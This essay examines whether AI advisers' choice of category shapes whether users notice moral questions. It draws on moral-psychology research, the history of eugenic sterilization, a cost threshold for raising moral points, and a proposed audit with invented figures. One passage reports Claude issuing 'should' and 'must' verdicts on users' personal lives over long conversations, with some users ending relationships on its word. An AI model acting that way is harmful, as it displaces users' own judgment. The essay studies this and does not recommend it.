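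Researchers could begin by having people code a sample of the existing Swedish texts for whether each one mentions a moral reason. They could then give assistants three versions of the care-home question, one that asks only about fees, one that adds that the mother wants to stay in her flat, and one that mentions the promise. If an assistant discussed the daughter's obligations only in response to the third version, it would be following her wording. If it raised the mother's wish in response to the second version without being asked, it would be recognizing a moral consideration from the facts.

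## Whether the adviser's category decides what is deliberated as moral

An assistant that answers the care-home question with a list of fees leaves out what the daughter owes her mother. She may still think about it. To show that advisers could stop people from debating a moral question at all, someone would have to defend five premises:

1. An adviser can't answer a question without putting it in some category.
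2. The category changes which reasons a person considers.
3. People seldom reclassify a question for themselves.
4. A few models advise very many people, so their mistakes about categories coincide.
5. Some decisions are irreversible, perhaps including many that follow transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If people miss the moral question before such a decision, they can't recover it afterwards.

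The strong conclusion is that the adviser's category decides whether people deliberate morally, and a weaker one is that it changes how likely they are to do so and how soon.

### Answers that leave the category open

An adviser doesn't have to choose a single category. If the daughter asks what a particular home charges, an assistant can name the fee without implying that her whole decision is about money. It can also ask what worries her most, or tell her that the choice involves her mother's wishes as well as safety and cost.

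An answer with five paragraphs on fees and one line on the mother's wishes mentions both, but most readers will come away thinking about fees. The first premise is true if it means only that every answer makes some reasons more prominent than others, and that is enough for the weak conclusion. The strong conclusion requires answers that leave out the moral side altogether, and nobody has counted how common those are.

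### What makes people notice a moral question

In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components. A person has to notice that her action affects others, judge what is right, want to do it more than she wants other things, and have the character to carry it through. Researchers call the first component moral awareness or moral sensitivity.

*Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) illustrates the importance of recognizing moral issues with the case of a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s. The coordinator reviewed photographs of a burnt-out Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when it was hit from behind, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for people had woken him at night when he started the job, but faded as he got used to the work.

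Jordan reports that nobody has demonstrated that people always notice a moral question before they judge it, so an adviser who keeps someone from noticing the question may not keep her from judging it. Rest and his colleagues later described components such as awareness and judgment as influencing one another. A man may feel certain that a colleague behaved badly and only then work out who got hurt. Among dental students, noticing ethical issues correlated with skill in moral judgment at 0.51 for freshmen, but at an unreliable 0.24 for juniors.

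Thomas Jones proposed in 1991 that moral awareness also depends on the issue. His "moral intensity" has six parts: how much harm or good is at stake, how far people agree that the act is wrong, how likely the effects are, how soon they will come, how close the decision-maker feels to the people affected, and how concentrated the effects are among those people.

One study in Jordan's review tested 291 people who gather information about their employers' competitors. The researchers varied how large the consequences in a story were and whether it used words such as "integrity" and "misrepresentation". People noticed the ethical issue more often when the consequences were large and when they believed others would condemn the act. The moral words made no reliable difference, although Jordan suspects they were too weak a cue. Not every study supports Jones's theory. *Moral intensity and ethical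 sensitivity in pre-service therapeutic sciences clinicians* reports no significant link between moral intensity and whether trainees recognized ethical principles, perhaps because the trainees had learned the principles as course material.

This research suggests that people are more likely to treat a question as moral when an adviser says who could get hurt, and how badly, than when it calls the question moral. If an assistant reminds the daughter that her mother has asked to stay in her flat, it has probably done most of what is needed for the daughter to treat the decision as a moral one, even if it never uses the word "duty".

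Experiments that tell people which category to use find modest effects. In *The Importance of Moral Construal* (Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues, 2012), students judged actions such as recycling and shoplifting either morally or by how practical or pleasant they were. The average ratings were almost the same (4.19 for moral judgments and 4.17 for the others in the largest experiment). Moral ratings were slightly more extreme. Based on the reported scores, they typically fell about 2.26 points from the average on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.15 for the other ratings. A clearer difference was that moral ratings better predicted whether students thought everyone should be required, or forbidden, to do the same.

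A larger effect appears when someone argues about harm. In *Ethical Champions, Emotions, Framing, and Team Ethical Decision Making*, Chen, Treviño and Humphrey studied 230 entrepreneurship students in 70 teams, each with a hidden actor. The teams ran an imaginary medical-marijuana company that was losing money. They had to decide how much of its production budget to move to a cheaper extraction method, which left a residue that might harm customers such as chemotherapy patients.

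In the control teams, the actor suggested moving nothing but didn't argue for it, and the teams moved 50% on average. When he argued that the residue would hurt people, they moved 17% if he sounded sympathetic and 14% if he sounded angry. The teams' shared recognition of an ethical issue accounted statistically for only about 8 of the 36 percentage points between the control teams and those that heard the angry argument. The actor was also arguing for moving nothing, so much of the effect may have come from that.

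These results support the second premise, together with the findings that cost messages lowered moral conviction and that fines made managers see a decision as a business one. They don't show that a category stops anyone from thinking of the other reasons.

### Whether people reclassify a question for themselves

People do overlook moral considerations they would accept as relevant. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* argues that this is not rare, since someone may act out of habit or not realize that an action breaks a promise. In another study that Jordan reviews, 111 television viewers watched a news story about a hit-and-run accident and answered questions worded to avoid hinting at ethics. On average, they mentioned 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues the researchers had identified and fewer than 2 of the 6 groups with a stake in the story.

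The student teams give some idea of how often people speak up. Only 22 of the 230 students argued consistently for the safer extraction method, and 6 of those used only business arguments, such as the market for organic products. But 67 students had privately wanted to move no more than a fifth of the budget to the risky method. Many students who preferred the cautious option therefore didn't argue for it consistently, and some may have seen the ethical problem and kept quiet. The 15 teams that moved most of their budget to the risky method spent about 15% of their discussion on ethical arguments, so they had heard the moral question and still chose that method.

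People also seem to reclassify a question easily once something prompts them to. In the largest of Van Bavel's experiments, students switched between moral and non-moral ratings every few seconds, following on-screen instructions. The daughter might likewise reclassify her question if her brother phoned and asked, "What does Mum want?" The third premise is therefore plausible for someone who consults only an assistant and acts at once, but much weaker for someone who talks to other people first.

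### Users who hand moral judgments to Claude

The best evidence from real conversations comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found Claude acting as a moral arbiter in conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out conversations with no plausible risk, such as most coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale because it treats "mild" and "moderate" as agreement.

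One rating covered users who delegated moral judgments to the assistant. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations were severe cases, 1 in 210 were moderate and 1 in 70 were mild. In severe cases, the user systematically left such judgments to Claude. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would have about 48,000 severe cases daily.

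In one group of severe cases, users repeatedly asked Claude questions about a partner, such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me". They generally accepted Claude's verdicts, and some decided to end relationships based directly on them.

Most of these users had asked for a moral verdict, so they already saw their question as moral. But "Does he love me" asks about someone's feelings. If Claude replied that the man was abusive, it turned a question about love into one about wrongdoing, and the user may have gone on seeing it that way. The published summaries combine many conversations, so they can't show how often this happened.

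Users rarely pushed back, partly because the researchers chose conversations in which users delegated their judgment, which excluded anyone who argued with every verdict. The researchers also found no case in the main sample where a user had clearly made a moral judgment that went against her own values. They could detect this only if she said so in the same conversation, and many people would never notice or never come back to say it.

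The study also can't detect the failure that matters most to the argument. If the daughter gets a good answer to her question about fees and thanks Claude, she hasn't delegated any moral judgment, so the conversation would probably score "none" even if she never thought about her mother's wish.

### When many people share an adviser

A family has several chances to catch a mistake when its members consult different advisers, and loses most of them when they share one. Suppose five relatives each ask an adviser about the mother's care, and each adviser has a 10% chance of overlooking her wish to stay at home. If the advisers err independently, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. If all five relatives consult one model that gives everyone the same answer, the chance is 1 in 10. Even if the advisers share an answer only a fifth of the time and are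 otherwise independent, the chance is about 1 in 50.

Different models make some of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. But those questions had correct answers, and nobody seems to have measured whether models overlook the same moral considerations. The audits of political advice give mixed evidence. Six models differed greatly in how often they took a side on Swedish policies, but six chatbots had a similar preference for existing policies.

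People word their questions differently, so a model won't make the same error with all of them. One relative might ask what a care home costs and another whether moving the mother there would be cruel, and the same model could treat the first question as financial and the second as moral. But people in similar situations may use similar words, especially at work. If thousands of managers ask how to cut staff costs, they are all likely to get answers about cost.

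Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, consider a future in which people consult separate AI advisers for separate goals, as they now consult different experts, then weigh the advice. That would bring back some of the variety. But a person has to categorize her question before she can choose an adviser, so someone who sees only a financial problem will consult the financial adviser. Erler and Müller suggest that people might ask a moral adviser to help them weigh the advice, which would work if they made a habit of it.

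Churches could also train or commission their own assistants, and rival companies could compete by raising questions that the others leave out. These products would mostly attract people who already want moral or religious advice, but they could reach others indirectly, because their users talk to neighbours, write to newspapers and vote.

### Irreversible decisions and the long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill want humanity to reflect before it takes irreversible steps. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. People may then have to decide quickly who can claim resources in space, or what rights digital minds should have. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help with many such problems, but warn that some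 choices will come before the best AI advice is available.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that company leaders and officials will probably hold back an AI system while they can see that a safety problem is unsolved, but may go ahead if the problem is obscure or commonly overlooked. Dai is writing about AI safety, but officials could miss moral questions about space or digital minds in the same way.

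Jones's six features suggest that people will find such questions hard to notice. The stakes are enormous, but the effects are uncertain and far off, the beings affected may not exist yet, and people don't agree on what would be wrong. Most people can see without help that it would be wrong to abandon an old woman who has fallen, but they may need an adviser to point out that a design choice could determine whether billions of digital minds suffer.

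To protect itself, a long reflection could require a public moral debate before any irreversible step, even if every adviser calls the step an engineering matter. Engineers can work out that a probe leaving the solar system at a tenth of the speed of light cannot be recalled, even if they disagree about whether to send it.

This rule works less well when a decision becomes irreversible gradually. Companies might create a billion digital workers, a few thousand at a time. They could stop after any batch, so no single batch would trigger a debate. By the time many people asked whether the workers could suffer, hospitals and power grids might depend on them. An adviser who had treated each batch as a staffing decision would have helped delay the question until it was very hard to act on the answer.

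### Eugenic sterilization as a test

For decades, American officials treated compulsory sterilization, a grave moral question, as a technical one. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907. More than 30 states eventually had such laws, and by the 1970s they had sterilized roughly 60,000 people, many of them in institutions for people officials called "feebleminded" or insane. Supporters presented the operations as a public-health measure based on the science of heredity.

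In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the power to compel vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. Virginia then sterilized Carrie Buck, a young woman who had become pregnant after a rape. The historian Paul Lombardo later showed that her lawyer had sided with the institution that wanted to operate. He also showed that her daughter, whom the state's witnesses had called abnormal, did well at school.

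Classifying sterilization as a medical matter didn't prevent moral opposition. Pennsylvania's governor, Samuel Pennypacker, vetoed a sterilization bill in 1905, two years before Indiana's law, and called such operations cruelty to helpless people whom the state had promised to protect. In 1913 New Jersey's supreme court struck down the state's sterilization law and warned that the same reasoning could extend to race. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilization in 1930, and Catholic opposition helped defeat bills in Louisiana.

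The medical category did make sterilization easier to carry out. The comparison with vaccination gave judges a respectable precedent. Decisions went to superintendents and medical boards, whose hearings few outsiders attended. Medical language also kept some victims from knowing they had anything to object to. Staff told Carrie Buck's sister Doris that her sterilization was an operation for appendicitis. She and her husband tried for years to have children, and she learned the truth only in old age.

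It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the category. Many supporters also argued in moral terms. Ministers preached about a duty to future generations, and Holmes wrote of the "sacrifices" the state could demand. These supporters had considered the moral question and answered it badly. Others wanted to save money on institutions or despised the people in them, and might have used whatever respectable language was available. Louisiana's example doesn't settle the matter, because its Catholics had bishops and votes as well as a different view of the question.

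The opposition was also slow to succeed. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilizing repeat offenders, but it didn't overrule *Buck v. Bell*. North Carolina carried out most of its roughly 7,600 sterilizations after the Second World War. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilized two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who couldn't read, had signed a form with an X, believing it was for contraceptive injections. Public outrage and the family's lawsuit led to federal rules on consent, and Virginia repealed its 1924 law in 1974.

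### The odds and the timing

Even if many people made the same mistake, the adviser's category would decide what a whole society deliberates as moral only if almost everyone missed the moral question or those who noticed it persuaded nobody. One person can be enough, as when a governor of Pennsylvania stopped a bill. If 100 million people consult the same model and only one in a thousand notices what it left out, 100,000 people can still write articles, found movements or go to court.

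An adviser's category could occasionally decide whether an issue is treated as moral after a single conversation, for example if the daughter signs a contract the next morning without speaking to anyone. The evidence on awareness and reclassification doesn't support this as a general rule, because people notice some moral issues unaided and can reclassify an issue as soon as something prompts them.

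The premises support the weak conclusion. An adviser who leaves out the people a decision would harm makes the user less likely to think of them, and if many users get similar answers, objectors will start with fewer allies. The size of this effect is unknown, and most persuasion effects that researchers have tracked over time fade.

Even so, a delay can do great harm. Between 1907 and 1974, American states sterilized an average of about 900 people a year, so if opponents of the sterilization laws had won ten years earlier, they might have spared thousands. Repealing the laws could not give those already sterilized the children they might have had. When a decision has a fixed deadline, such as the launch of a probe that nobody can call back, an adviser who only delays the moral question may end up deciding the matter, because an objection raised after the launch comes too late to stop it.

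## How an adviser should decide whether to treat a question as moral

An adviser can leave out a moral reason that matters, as when it tells the daughter about fees and never mentions that her mother wants to stay in her flat. It can also raise one that doesn't matter, as when a man asks how to descale his mother's kettle and gets a paragraph on what children owe their parents. An adviser that tried to eliminate either mistake would make more of the other, so it needs some way to weigh the two risks.

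### A threshold for speaking up

Let p be the chance that careful reflection would find a weighty moral reason in a question. Let C_miss be the cost of leaving such a reason out, and C_over the cost of a needless mention. If the adviser stays silent, its expected cost is p × C_miss. If it speaks, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Speaking is better when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_over

which rearranges to

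p > C_over / (C_over + C_miss)

If omitting a weighty moral reason is 20 times as bad as making a needless remark, the adviser should mention any moral reason that has more than a 1/21 (about 5%) chance of being weighty, even if it probably isn't.

Medical researchers proposed the same rule for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and H is the harm to one who doesn't. If B is 20 and H is 1, the threshold is again 1/21. Doctors haven't widely adopted the rule, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones they act on.

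The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from someone's threshold how they weigh the two errors. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, someone who wants an adviser to raise a moral point whenever it has at least a one-in-ten chance of mattering is treating an omission as nine times as bad as a needless remark.

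The costs and probabilities below are invented.

| Question | C_over | C_miss | Threshold | Guess at p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken or lentil soup for lunch? | 1 | 2 | 33% | 25% |
| Should my mother move into a care home? | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 90% |
| Should the law let clinics rank embryos by their predicted traits? | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 99% |

On these figures, the adviser should help with lunch without mentioning chickens, but should raise the moral side of the other two questions. A law on embryo selection could affect parents, children and disabled people for decades, so leaving out the moral side would be a very serious mistake. However, p is so high for this question that almost any threshold would give the same result. The harder problem is deciding which moral reasons to mention and in what order.

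The formula also leaves out what the user already knows. If the daughter has written two paragraphs about her promise to her mother, reminding her of it adds nothing. The adviser can account for this by multiplying p by the chance that she would otherwise overlook the reason. If p is 90% and that chance is 30%, the product is 27%, which is above the threshold, so the adviser should mention the reason. If the chance is 2%, the product is 1.8%, which is below the threshold, so the adviser can answer her question without mentioning it.

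### Who sets the costs

The ratings of harm in the formula are themselves moral judgments, and the formula can't show which ratings are right. Someone who thinks chicken farming is a serious wrong might rate the harm of omission at 10 instead of 2. The threshold for the lunch question would then fall from 33% to 9%, and the adviser should mention the chickens.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar point about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Some philosophers reply that scientists can just report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Even if that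 works for scientists, an adviser can't avoid the decision this way, because it has to either mention the moral reason or leave it out.

Rudner wanted scientists to pursue objectivity by stating their value judgments precisely instead of making them unconsciously. If a developer publishes "we treat an omission as 20 times as bad as a needless remark," others can dispute that moral judgment more easily than they could dispute a vague instruction to avoid preaching.

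In medicine, patients can decide how to weigh the risks. In the version of the model that Djulbegovic and colleagues propose, a patient who gives the harms of treatment twice as much weight needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment. This is fair because the patient bears both risks. In the care-home case, a needless remark annoys the daughter, but an omission could lead to her mother losing her home. The daughter's tolerance for remarks therefore can't determine the ratio.

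### When constant mention dulls attention

An adviser with a low threshold for treating questions as moral will comment often. Suppose a user asks 100 questions, each with a 6% chance of having a weighty moral side. At a 5% threshold, the adviser comments on all 100, and about six of the comments matter. If the user stops reading the comments after the first 20, she will miss about five of those six.

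Doctors have this problem with pop-up alerts in medical software. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined over a million reminders about recommended care sent to 112 primary care clinicians. For each extra reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient.

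Acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, which suggests that volume and repetition reduce acceptance more than familiarity does. But this part of the study covered only six reminders. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, however, described growing used to alerts, until "you just click through them automatically".

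A sentence within an answer is less disruptive than a pop-up, so users may tolerate more such remarks. Still, C_over should include how much a needless remark reduces users' attention to later ones. An adviser can limit this effect by being brief and not repeating itself. For example, mentioning farm animals once is enough for someone who asks about lunch every day.

### Five policies for one question

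Suppose the daughter asks only what care homes in her area charge. An adviser could follow any of five policies. The prices are invented.

| Policy | What the daughter reads |
|---|---|
| Follow her category | "Homes near you charge £1,100 to £1,500 a week." |
| Ask her | "Are you comparing prices, or still deciding whether she should move?" |
| Name the category and one rival | The prices, then "That covers the cost. Whether your mother agrees to move is a separate question." |
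| Present several framings | The prices, then a paragraph each on safety, her mother's wishes, her own health and her brother's share |
| Take a position | "Don't move her unless she agrees. Carers at home would cost about the same." |

For most questions, including the one about the kettle, an adviser is right to use the category the user chose. This approach fails when the user didn't mean her wording to rule out other considerations.

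Asking the user works well when the answer depends on something only she knows, such as whether her mother has already agreed. But she then has to send another message, and questions aren't automatically neutral. When Teng and colleagues told a chatbot to shift people's moral ratings, they instructed it to present serious ethical considerations "through questions and comparisons, without judging the user".

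Taking a position is appropriate when the user asks for one or the case is clear, such as if she planned to forge her mother's signature. Taking one as a general policy is risky. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, Claude told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating or gaming, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges. Users asked its permission and often adopted its language as their own standard.

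When someone else stands to lose from a personal question, the best default seems to be for the adviser to name the category it is using and one rival category. This takes a sentence or two, and the daughter still gets the prices she asked for. To choose a good rival, the adviser can reasonably ask what the person most affected would say if she were present. The mother, for example, would probably raise something other than the discount on a twelve-month contract.

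A legislator's aide who asks about embryo selection needs several framings, because the law will bind people who see the issue differently. She also has more time to read them.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can't make their models neutral, which would rule out neutrality as a way to avoid this choice. A moderate view is still a political position. Staying out of a dispute tends to help whoever is stronger, and the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. Nobody can fully check for neutrality either, because an answer's effects are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden. Models also learn from text and human ratings that contain biases.

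They add, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they describe eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its answer as biased. Across many answers, a developer can have the model treat all users alike, have it mirror each user's own views, or document its biases. The eighth way is to give users a choice of systems with different biases.

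Refusing to answer is fair and easy to understand, but useless to someone who needs to know her rights. Giving related information can suggest a view by accident. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that schools currently get 30%, the figure may look like a recommendation. Labeling a bias doesn't remove it, and people can be influenced by a model even when they know it is biased.

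These techniques mostly concern which side an answer takes, but the argument about degrees also applies to categories. For example, an answer that gives prices and one sentence about the mother's consent is less lopsided than one that gives only prices.

Presenting many viewpoints is also different from aiming for the middle. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which covering more legitimate viewpoints was associated with somewhat lower scores for political neutrality. A developer who rewards a model for sounding centrist may therefore get fewer framings from it.

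### The honest broker

Political scientists have asked similar questions about human experts. In *SERIES*, Pielke summarizes four roles from his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, which illustrates them with a visitor who wants to know where to eat. A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy, and would describe a healthy diet. A science arbiter answers factual questions, and would respond to the visitor's questions like a hotel concierge. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option, and would recommend a favourite restaurant. An honest broker sets out the options or adds new ones, and would describe all the restaurants.

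Pielke reserves his criticism for "stealth" advocates, who present a preference as if it were science. An adviser does this, intentionally or not, if it weighs safety against the mother's freedom without saying so and then calls residential care "the appropriate level of support."

He also compares a group deciding whether to shelter from a tornado with one deciding whether to permit abortion. Information about the tornado's path can settle the first decision, but no amount of information will settle the abortion debate. An adviser has to work out which of these a question resembles, and the comparison doesn't help much with mixed cases like the daughter's, where she needs both facts about falls and a view about consent.

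The American Scientist review of the book (2008) objects that the boundary moves as knowledge grows. Climate science, for instance, turned driving and heating from matters of lifestyle into conduct that people criticize. The review also cites racial discrimination, because biologists showed that skin colour doesn't track significant differences in ability. That example is weaker, since discrimination would have been wrong whatever biologists found.

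Its other objection is that experts sometimes help more by narrowing the options. In 1984 the Warnock report in Britain proposed allowing regulated research on human embryos only up to 14 days old, which gave a bitterly divided public a rule it could accept. This is a good argument for letting public committees narrow the options, but an AI adviser that quietly settled on 14 days would lack their mandate, so an aide working on embryo selection is better off with a broker. Pielke himself thinks committees make the best brokers because any one person has blind spots. Any one model probably does too, so developers could ask groups of people with different views to draft the list of considerations for common questions.

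### Assistants designed for moral questions

Philosophers have also proposed AI systems specifically for moral advice. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main designs. One kind would decide what is right on the user's behalf, but people disagree about which moral theory it should use, and users might lose the habit of judging for themselves. Another would apply the user's own principles, which could reinforce them even when they are bad. A Socratic assistant would offer considerations and ask questions, but leave the decision to the user.

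Galatolo and colleagues favour an assistant that shows its reasoning, and they tested two steps of it in open models. A model first derived a specific rule from an abstract value, such as what loyalty requires in a particular situation, and then checked whether an action followed the rule. The models were worse at deriving rules. Gemma 3-12B, for example, reasoned acceptably 80% of the time when deriving rules and 98% when applying them. The program that graded this reasoning was right only about 75% of the time in tests, so the exact figures are unreliable. The models tested are also much less capable than today's best.

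Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, four personas: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor and a "virtue exemplar" who mixes the other three. The models responded to six dilemmas, including one about a pregnant woman whose fetus has Down syndrome. The Socratic questioner had a higher average rating than the virtue exemplar, 5.95 to 5.64. But the virtue exemplar got the highest final score, 5.36 against 4.60 for the Socratic questioner, because the researchers multiplied each persona's average by a measure of how even its ratings were, which favours a persona designed to be balanced. No real users took part, so the study can't show which persona helps people think.

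In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) present CONSIDER, a University of Oxford prototype that gives the user an opponent. They built it for disputes such as abortion and immigration, where they don't expect the two sides to compromise. They follow John Stuart Mill, who thought that an opposing view may be true or partly true, and that even a false one helps people understand their own.

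The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete. One AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to correct. Another uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees. A third argues from that profile, which stops it from drifting towards her position. Afterwards she gets an analysis of where the two sides agreed, how open she was to counterarguments, and which moral concerns came up.

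Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, and Hohnen-Ford and colleagues list seven risks that emerged:

- People may come to prefer arguing with AI to arguing with each other.
- They may let the system form their moral beliefs for them.
- The opposing views may come from a narrow range.
- The tool may encourage the idea that technology can fix social problems.
- Disagreement may harden people's views.
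- Users may try to win instead of trying to understand.
- Some may find the conversation distressing.

Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values. It also starts from a list of topics that its designers already consider moral, so it can't help someone who hasn't noticed that her question has a moral side. The designers suggest that general assistants could switch into a similar mode when a contested moral topic comes up. Such an assistant would need something like the threshold rule to decide when to switch, and a user who asked about fees might not want a debate.

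### Objections to raising the moral side

Presenting several views can create false balance. Fisher and colleagues asked models questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and thought these questions called for direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave a range of viewpoints 69% of the time. An adviser can avoid false balance by saying how strong each reason is. If the aide has heard that embryo selection guarantees a clever child, the adviser should tell her that it doesn't, and present several views only on questions such as how much freedom parents should have.

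Paternalism means interfering with someone for her own good, so the objection that unrequested moral remarks are paternalistic fits poorly when the adviser mentions the mother's consent for the mother's sake. It fits better when an adviser tells a healthy man to think about his cholesterol. Still, the daughter is an adult who asked for prices, and she may resent the suggestion that she has forgotten her mother. A neutral sentence such as "You may already have discussed this with her" reduces that risk.

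Answers that try to cover every view can also overload the reader, because they tend to be long and include irrelevant points. This is a reason for an adviser in a personal conversation to name one rival view and offer the rest on request.

The hardest objection to answer is that choosing which framings to offer is itself a framing. An adviser that offers "cost, safety and your mother's wishes" has already left out the brother and the public funding of home care. Benchmarks that measure how many viewpoints a model covers have the same weakness. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these benchmarks can count only the viewpoints their designers collected, and that it matters who judged those viewpoints reasonable. Every list has this problem, but a published list with named contributors is easier to correct than one hidden in a model's training.

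### An audit anyone could run

Outsiders have few good ways to check what assistants leave out. Researchers gave seven chatbots political quizzes for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* and found that most gave up their neutral stance after one or two nudges. The researchers know of no shared industry benchmark for political bias, and can't tell whether outsiders have audited the developers' own tests. Political quizzes also don't measure how assistants categorize issues, which a small team could test with a spreadsheet in a few weeks.

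The team would begin by writing matched questions, which describe the same situation in different words. Some should take the daughter's point of view and some her brother's. Half should ask for the recommendation first, and half for the reasons first. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such changes shift whom models blame, while superficial edits matter little. The team also needs control questions with no moral side, such as the one about the kettle, to catch needless moral remarks. They should ask each question many times, always in a new chat, because answers vary.

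Next they remove anything that identifies the assistant and give the answers to two coders who don't know what the team expects to find. For each reason on a list, the coders mark whether it comes first, comes later or doesn't appear. The team can then calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 90% of the marks and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.75. Wu and colleagues reached an average of 0.73, but the lead researcher then coded the remaining 80% of the material alone. Having both coders mark everything would be safer.

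The audit also needs a human baseline from people with differing views who answer the same questions. The team should report each group separately so that a large group's answers don't hide a small group's. A benchmark described in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar for 60 questions. It groups people by opinion, and a judge model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well an answer represents each person.

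The invented results below are for 50 answers to the care-home question. The human groups are 50 people who put family duty first and 50 who put individual choice first.

| Reason | Assistant: first | Assistant: later | Assistant: absent | Duty group: raised it | Choice group: raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 31 | 15 | 4 | 60% | 66% |
| Risk of falls | 14 | 30 | 6 | 84% | 80% |
| Daughter's exhaustion | 3 | 27 | 20 | 52% | 70% |
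| Mother's wish to stay | 2 | 13 | 35 | 78% | 92% |
| Brother's share | 0 | 6 | 44 | 64% | 28% |
| Public funding of home care | 0 | 1 | 49 | 8% | 10% |

The assistant left out the mother's wish in 70% of its answers, although most people in both groups raised it. This is strong evidence that the assistant should have mentioned it more often. The evidence on the brother's share is less clear, because the groups disagree about whether it matters. Almost nobody mentioned public funding, so the comparison can't show whether the assistant should have. A comparison with people's answers misses any consideration that those people also overlook. In 1960, for example, it would not have revealed that advice had left out second-hand smoke. Adding people who live in care homes, or who have been refused home care, would help a little.

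The audit can also test a change of policy. Suppose the developer has the assistant name one rival category, and the team repeats the test. The mother's wish is now missing from 5 of the 50 care-home answers instead of 35, but 10 of the 50 kettle answers contain a needless moral remark, up from none. The new policy prevents 30 omissions and adds 10 needless remarks, so adopting it looks like an easy choice.

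But people ask about kettles far more often than about care homes. If there are 100 household questions for every one like the daughter's, the new policy produces about 33 needless remarks for each omission it prevents. Someone who thinks an omission is 20 times as bad as a needless remark should reject the policy. If the developer could cut needless remarks to 1 in 50 household answers, there would be only about 3 for each omission prevented, and the same person should accept it.
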